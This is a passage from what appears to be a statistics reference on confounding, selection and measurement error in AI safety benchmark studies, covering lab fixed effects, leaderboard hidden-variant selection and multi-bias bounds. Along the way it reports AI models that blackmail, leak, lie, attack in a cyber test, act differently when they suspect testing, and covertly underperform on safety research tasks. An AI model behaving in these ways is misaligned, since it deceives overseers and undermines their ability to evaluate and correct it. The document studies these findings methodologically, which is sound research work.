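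A leave-one-lab-out test repeats the analysis without each lab in turn to check whether a single lab drives the result. In one case from the audit, across the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference of about 1.0 stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever lab the researchers omitted, which is good evidence that no single lab produced it. But the test cannot remove a confounder that operates across many labs, because the remaining labs still differ in the same way.

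Lab fixed effects do change the estimate. They give each lab its own starting level:

outcome = β × exposure + α_lab + error

This is equivalent to subtracting the lab's average from each model's exposure and outcome, then fitting one line to the differences. The subtraction removes anything constant within a lab, measured or not, which is why the slope in the two-lab example fell to zero.

Fixed effects assume that the slope is the same in every lab. If capability makes models safer at OpenAI and less safe at Mistral, the estimate is a weighted average that may describe neither lab. Researchers should therefore also publish each lab's correlation, as the audit does. They may still need clustered standard errors, because two models built on the same base can resemble each other more than they resemble their lab's other models.

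### When a whole cluster shares the exposure

Some exposures do not vary within a lab. For example, a researcher might ask whether labs that publish a safety policy produce safer models. Fixed effects cannot help here because they remove the exposure along with the confounders, so a sensitivity analysis is more useful. In 2026, Strezhnev extended omitted variable analysis to such exposures.

A regression on individual models makes the effect of a shared exposure look too fragile, just as a regression on individual answers would for the honesty correlation in *The MASK Benchmark*. Strezhnev corrects for this with η², the share of the unexplained outcome variance that lies between clusters. For clusters of equal size, the quantity f² that determines the robustness value obeys

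f² from individuals = η² × f² from cluster averages

This is because f² divides the variance the exposure explains by the variance left over. Averaging within clusters leaves the numerator unchanged and removes the within-cluster part of the denominator. A researcher can therefore divide the individual-level f² by η² and then calculate the robustness value as usual.

Strezhnev applied the correction to the study of sea-level rise and climate attitudes, which had 2,845 respondents in 932 US counties. Only 32% of the unexplained variance in attitudes was between counties. The correction raised the published robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

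The extreme scenario changed even more. In the original analysis, the confounder needed to explain only 0.59% of the variance in exposure to overturn the result. But a county-level confounder cannot explain why people in the same county disagree, and correcting for this raises the requirement to 1.83%. Party identification, the study's benchmark, explained about 0.5%, which is just below the original requirement but well below the corrected one.

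For AI labs, the correction can make a finding look more robust to confounding while weakening the evidence that it is not due to chance. Suppose a researcher compares 40 models, four from each of ten labs, and the labs' safety policies yield an f² of 0.15. Half of the unexplained variance lies between labs. The table gives this report's calculations.

| | 40 individual models | Ten lab averages |
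|---|---|---|
| f² | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Robustness value | 32% | 42% |
| t-statistic | 2.39 | 1.55 |
| Value of t needed at the 5% level | 2.02 | 2.31 |

The ten averages are the right basis for both judgements. With them, a confounder would have to be stronger than the regression on models implies, but the association is no longer significant. Strezhnev notes that the method does not yet have a version for cluster-robust confidence intervals, and suggests that the simplest solution is to run the regression at the level where the exposure varies. This has few drawbacks, and it avoids benchmarks that overstate a finding's robustness by including differences within clusters.

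Capability and compute vary within labs, so the correction applies to them only when a study analyses individual answers and treats each model as a cluster.

### Correlations between safety tests

The audit also compared safety tests with each other, and an early result shows how misleading results from only a few models can be. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful, multi-step task a model completes.

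Across 18 models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised on R-Judge had a correlation of +0.02 with its safety on AgentHarm. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging others fairly and refusing to do harm.

Chance could explain the early result without any confounder. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would reach that level about as often. The later figure is also imprecise, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which lab is omitted. Another early correlation, between MMLU and the same R-Judge measure, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

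AgentHarm correlated much more strongly with jailbreak safety, at +0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for capability. Resampling whole labs gave a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97, so the result does not depend on treating the 19 models as independent.

Two other models, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, had jailbreak scores but no valid AgentHarm result. The researchers tried every combination of 101 possible AgentHarm scores for each of them. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, so the missing results could not have reversed its sign. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the lab-resampled interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90. That interval includes zero, so the correlation's statistical significance depends on the missing scores.

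A common cause is likely here, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and a lab that trains all its models to refuse would raise both scores. By this reference's calculation, the lab accounts for 62% of the variance in AgentHarm scores across 18 models, compared with about 41% if models were assigned to labs at random. The researchers interpret the correlation as evidence that the tests measure something similar, which is compatible with a common cause. A common cause would, however, count against a causal claim, such as that training a model to do well on AgentHarm will also protect it against jailbreaks.

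AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, had the highest safety score (0.89), but it may have lacked the skill to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

### Lessons from sibling studies

Lab fixed effects work like the sibling comparisons that epidemiologists have long used. To study whether an exposure during pregnancy harms children, for example, they compare siblings whose mother was exposed in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share parents and much of their upbringing, and what they share cannot confound the comparison.

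Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012) used algebra and simulations in *Sibling comparison designs* to show that comparing siblings removes confounding by everything they share but magnifies confounding by what they do not share. If siblings resemble each other less in the confounders than in the exposure, the sibling comparison is always more biased than a comparison of unrelated people.

The formula bias = γ × δ helps explain this. Here δ is the covariance of the hidden factor and the exposure, divided by the variance of the exposure. Suppose every lab gives the same amount of extra safety training to its most capable models. This training varies only within labs, so a within-lab comparison keeps all of its covariance with capability. But the comparison removes the differences in capability between labs, which shrinks the variance in the denominator and makes δ larger in magnitude.

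Across 18 of the audit's models, differences between labs account for 62% of the variance in published GPQA scores, by this reference's calculation, and the remaining 38% lies within labs. If GPQA were the exposure, a factor like this would cause 2.6 times (1 / 0.38) as much bias within labs as in the full sample.

Release date is a likely confounder. A lab's newer models are usually more capable and have also received its newer safety training. The positive correlations within Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore reflect improved safety training rather than an effect of capability. Comparing a large and a small model released at the same time would avoid this, although the lab may still post-train them differently.

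Measurement error causes a similar problem. The simulations and algebra in *Sibling comparison designs* show that random error in the exposure weakens an association more within sibling pairs than between unrelated people. If 10% of the variance in measured capability were error, an ordinary slope would shrink by 10%. With only 38% of the variance left within labs, the same error would make up 26% of the within-lab variance and shrink the within-lab slope by 26%. A correlation that disappears within labs is therefore weaker evidence of confounding than it seems. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues, in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, warn that sibling studies may sometimes introduce more bias than they remove.

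Sampling error is a small problem in the audit. A typical GPQA score has a standard error of 3.3 points, while the standard deviation across models is 18.2 points, so sampling error makes up about 3% of the variance overall and perhaps 9% within labs. A larger problem is that two knowledge tests may poorly measure the abilities that matter for blackmail. Training compute figures could have much larger errors, since outsiders have to estimate them for most closed models.

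Researchers can check for this problem by comparing groups measured with different accuracy. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* studies siblings in Sweden and Denmark. In both countries, the estimated effect was smaller among siblings than in the whole population. Danish mothers reported their own weight, while Swedish mothers were weighed by staff at the first antenatal visit. If measurement error had caused the reduction, the reduction should have been larger in Denmark, but it was similar in both countries. For AI models, researchers could compare labs that disclose their training compute with labs whose compute outsiders have estimated.

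Sibling studies also implicitly leave out families with one child, and results from larger families may not apply to the rest, as *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* explains. The within-lab correlations in the audit likewise cover only six of its 12 labs. Labs that release many models tend to be large, and small labs may train differently.

Two reports from late 2026 each compare models from a single lab. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less than Claude Mythos 5 in replays of a cybersecurity test, but more often said they were being tested. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed less of its coding work when the tasks were presented as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap.

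Each comparison is within a single lab, but capability, training and release date changed together, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of capability. In the Claude comparison, the newer models may also have attacked less because they suspected they were being tested, in which case the lower rate might not hold in real use.

### Comparing a model with itself

Fixed effects can also remove differences between individual models if each model has several data points. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in ten countries, using each country's main language. It included 450 jailbreak prompts for each country that reflected local conditions. For example, some of the South Korean prompts concern fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay instead of rent.

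Each model's general ability in each language was also measured with 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, ability correlated at −0.47 with the rate of successful attacks. Models seemed safer in languages they handled well.

The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to account for how safe a model was overall and how hard a language was overall. The correlation fell to −0.03, so models were no safer in the languages they were unusually good at.

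This adjustment removes any confounder that is constant for a model, including its lab, training recipe and size. It also removes the model's overall capability, so the result concerns only differences in ability between languages within the same model and cannot show whether more capable models are safer.

Those differences are small. Average scores ranged from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Asking the same questions in every language cancels some of this error, but the rest could make up much of the variation left after the adjustment. The problem that Frisell and colleagues describe may therefore have hidden a real effect of language ability.

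The models' language ability does not explain the differences between countries either. Models scored almost the same in Indonesian (85.3%) and Arabic (84.7%), but attacks succeeded 39% of the time in Indonesia and 57% in the United Arab Emirates. Because each country had its own prompts and only one language, the cause could be the language, the local topics or how well the intent behind the prompts was disguised.

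Choi and colleagues also measured whether models noticed a cultural mistake hidden in an ordinary request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you gift. Language ability correlated with this skill at +0.84, which fell to +0.23 after the same adjustment. This weak remaining correlation suggests that the adjustment left some useful variation in language ability.

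Across the ten models, those that resisted more attacks also tended to detect more cultural mistakes. The correlation between successful attacks and cultural awareness was −0.74, but it weakened to −0.27 and was no longer significant without the three models with downloadable weights. Two of those three, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, each failed to resist more than 90% of attacks and detected fewer than 15% of the mistakes. Seven models are too few to show that the two skills are unrelated among closed models, but the −0.74 correlation depends heavily on two models whose developers may have done less post-training for both skills.

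## Hidden selection of models on leaderboards

A sample of models can mislead even if the models in it are well understood, because researchers may not know how many others were left out. Leaderboards, which rank models by test score, have this problem because a company can test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best result.

### The best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private model variants that Meta tested there in the month before it released Llama 4.

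A company can raise its leaderboard score by testing several variants and reporting only the best result, even if the variants are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them, so a company that reported only the higher score would have gained four places without having a better model.

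LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks its best score benefits from noise. LMArena argues more convincingly that the benefit is small. It calculates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes gradually remove this advantage. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several variants, but marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Meta's gain is unknown because the final scores of its private variants are not public.

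Fresh votes are no help on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, where a lucky variant stays lucky.

### How many variants a lead can withstand

Outsiders cannot correct a published leaderboard lead for the number of hidden variants because they don't know that number. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take for the lead to lose its statistical support.

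The answer depends on how similar the variants are. If they get mostly the same questions right, they are lucky or unlucky together, and testing more of them adds little. The relevant correlation is between the variants' scores over repeated draws of the benchmark's questions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the lead over the rival model by its standard error. The result, z, was 2.61 for the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models.
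2. Assume that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival. This is the assumption under which luck is most likely to produce a lead without any real advantage.
3. For an assumed minimum correlation between the variants, calculate the probability that the luckiest of k variants would lead by at least z.
4. Find the largest k for which this probability is at most 5%.

Repeating the last two steps for other correlations gives a curve. The probability in the third step is

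p(k) = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is the luck that all the variants share, which follows a standard bell curve, and Φ gives the probability that a value from such a curve falls below a given point. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of the k variants reaches z once H is fixed. The correlation between two variants' leads, r, is

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

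where ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's.

For the top model, ρ_b was 0.57. A single variant would reach a z of 2.61 by chance 0.45% of the time. If the leads of 17 variants were independent, the best would reach it 7.4% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence. But if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, r is 0.49 and the probability stays at or below 5%. At that correlation, the lead therefore remains significant with 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

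| Minimum correlation between variants | Variants the lead can withstand | After allowing for errors in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is lower because z and ρ_b are estimated from the winner's results, so selection can distort them too. To withstand 27 variants after this adjustment, the lead would need a minimum correlation of 0.85. The highest minimum correlation in 12 public families of similar models was 0.79.

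The curve uses the minimum correlation because an average can hide an outlier. A family of near-copies plus one very different variant has a high average correlation, but that variant gives the company another real chance at a lucky score.

Like a robustness value, the curve shows what would be enough to undermine a finding, not whether it happened. Its guarantee also assumes that the company fixed its set of variants in advance, so it does not hold if developers adjusted new variants in response to benchmark results.

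### Most leads were too small to begin with

Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead lacked statistical support even assuming nobody tested hidden variants. The median z was 0.17, about a tenth of the 1.645 threshold for a single model. Ordinary sampling error is therefore a much bigger problem for this leaderboard than selection. With 27 variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the other three claims also lose their support. The method gives no result for the third because the two models are too similar, but that claim keeps its support under a cruder correction that ignores correlation.

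Correlation between variants changes the threshold noticeably when a lead is large enough to matter. With ρ_b = 0.5, 27 variants with a correlation of 0.42 require the same threshold as about 19 independent ones (z = 2.77). At a correlation of 0.86, they require the same threshold as about five (z = 2.31).

However, it is hard to say which correlation is right. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. With all the questions pooled, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard averages benchmark scores, so a benchmark with few questions counts as much as one with many. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU has 14,042, so chance affects the GSM8K score much more. GSM8K produced 91% of the sampling variance in the average, and the versions agreed less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46.

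This figure assumes that a new edition of MMLU would have different questions on the same subjects. If the subjects could change too, the correlation rises to 0.92, because all five versions are strong and weak in the same subjects. The higher correlation is still not enough to support the leaderboard's top claim. Changing the subjects also makes the rival's score move more closely with the winner's, and the minimum correlation needed to withstand 27 variants rises from 0.69 to 0.86, before any allowance for errors in the inputs.

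### Models that labs do not release

In safety research, the missing models may be ones that a lab decided not to release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks alone, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. There may be more such models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies worry about the safety of models that are still internal.

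Suppose labs build nine models, one for each combination of capability and safety scores from 1 to 3. Capability and safety are then uncorrelated. A commercial lab releases a model if its two scores add up to at least 4, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A cautious lab releases a model only if it is at least as safe as it is capable, because a more capable model can do more harm. The table shows which models each rule would release.

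| | Safety 1 | Safety 2 | Safety 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | Cautious | Cautious | Both |
| Capability 2 | Neither | Both | Both |
| Capability 3 | Commercial | Commercial | Both |

Under each rule, six of the nine models are released. Among those six, the correlation between capability and safety is −0.5 under the commercial rule and +0.5 under the cautious one. An outsider who tested every released model without error would still find a correlation that doesn't exist among all nine.

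OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits the cautious rule. If most withheld models are like it, selection makes capable models look safer than they are. This bias could help explain a finding that capability improves safety, but not the finding in *The MASK Benchmark* that models trained with more compute lie more.

Yang and Chen's approach of counting hidden models also works here. In the invented study of forty models, 12 of 20 large models and 4 of 20 small ones deceived. If labs had withheld 20 small deceptive models, the true deception rate would be 60% in both groups. If the withheld models were large, it would take 40 honest ones to explain the difference. Ten withheld large models that deceived would instead raise the risk ratio from 3 to 3.7. These are this reference's own calculations, and someone with knowledge of the labs could judge whether such numbers are plausible. The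 agent-safety audit could try every possible score for two missing results because the models lacking them were known, but outsiders have no list of withheld models.

Richer labs can also more easily afford to train several versions of a model and release the safest. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, models trained on the same data recipe differed in vulnerability with a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points. By this reference's calculation, the safest of ten such versions would be about 5.3 points less vulnerable than the average, if the lab could measure vulnerability accurately. That is more than the standard deviation of 3.5 points between recipes. The difference in safety is real, so it would persist on new tests, unlike a lead gained by luck on a leaderboard.

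Access also matters after release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Most evaluators therefore had to wait. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that researchers can attack a model with downloadable weights in ways that are impossible through a company's interface. They may find more failures in open models simply because they can test them more thoroughly.

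### Several biases at once

Confounding, selection and measurement error can all affect the same finding. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, extend the bias factor for risk ratios to cover all three:

observed risk ratio / true risk ratio ≤ confounding factor × selection factor × measurement factor

The confounding factor is Ding and VanderWeele's bias factor, ab / (a + b − 1), where a and b are the confounder's two risk ratios.

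The selection factor is the product of two terms of the same form, one for the exposed group and one for the unexposed group. Each term combines two numbers, which measure how strongly some characteristic affects the outcome and how unevenly that characteristic is spread between included and excluded models.

The measurement factor is the largest ratio of how often the test records the outcome in exposed cases to how often it does so in unexposed cases with the same true behavior.

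In the study of forty models, suppose that a training choice is twice as common among large models and doubles the rate of deception. Confounding could then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most 4/3, so the observed ratio of 3 would fall to no less than 2.25. Suppose also that selection has strengths of 2 and 1.5 in each group, which gives a factor of 1.2 per group and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 overall. Finally, suppose that the test detects deception 1.6 times as often in large models, perhaps because small ones often have no consistent belief to contradict. The product of the three factors is 3.07, enough to explain the whole finding, although none exceeds 1.6.

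Smith and colleagues also generalise the E-value. Their multi-bias E-value assumes that every link in every bias is equally strong, and is the smallest such strength that would be enough to explain a finding away. The table gives this reference's calculations for the forty models.

| Biases allowed for | Strength needed for the risk ratio of 3 | Strength needed for the lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
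| Confounding only | 5.45 | 1.60 |
| Confounding and selection | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| Confounding and measurement error | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| All three | 1.71 | 1.12 |

The total bias in the middle column is the same in every row. The required strength of each link falls because more links contribute to that bias, so the value of 1.71 is not evidence that the finding is wrong. It does show how much the value of 5.45 depends on assuming there is no selection or measurement error. That assumption is hard to defend when labs choose which models to release and tests suit some models better than others.

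The full calculation can still support a finding. Smith and colleagues apply it to a study in Zimbabwe, in which children infected with HIV before birth had 6.75 times the odds of being severely underweight for their length at age two. Mothers who struggled to afford food may have been more likely to join the study, and the researchers had not adjusted for family circumstances. Assuming plausible strengths for selection and confounding, the two together bias the ratio by a factor of at most 2.27. Dividing by that factor reduces the estimate to about 3 and its lower confidence limit to 1.23. The multi-bias E-value is 4.64, compared with 13.0 for confounding alone (this reference's calculation).

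The order of the biases affects what the numbers mean. If outsiders test models only after release, the measurement factor concerns only released models. But labs often run their own imperfect safety tests before deciding whether to release a model. Measurement error then comes before selection, and Smith and colleagues give a separate version of the bound for that order.

The bounds apply to risk ratios, and Smith and colleagues say that extending them to differences in means may be especially hard. To apply the bounds to a correlation, such as the one between compute and honesty, a researcher would first have to divide the models into groups, and the result would depend on the cut-off. The bounds also assume that all the biases push in the same direction. If labs mostly withhold large models that deceive, selection lowers the observed risk ratio, and allowing for confounding alone could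 then make the finding look weaker than it is.
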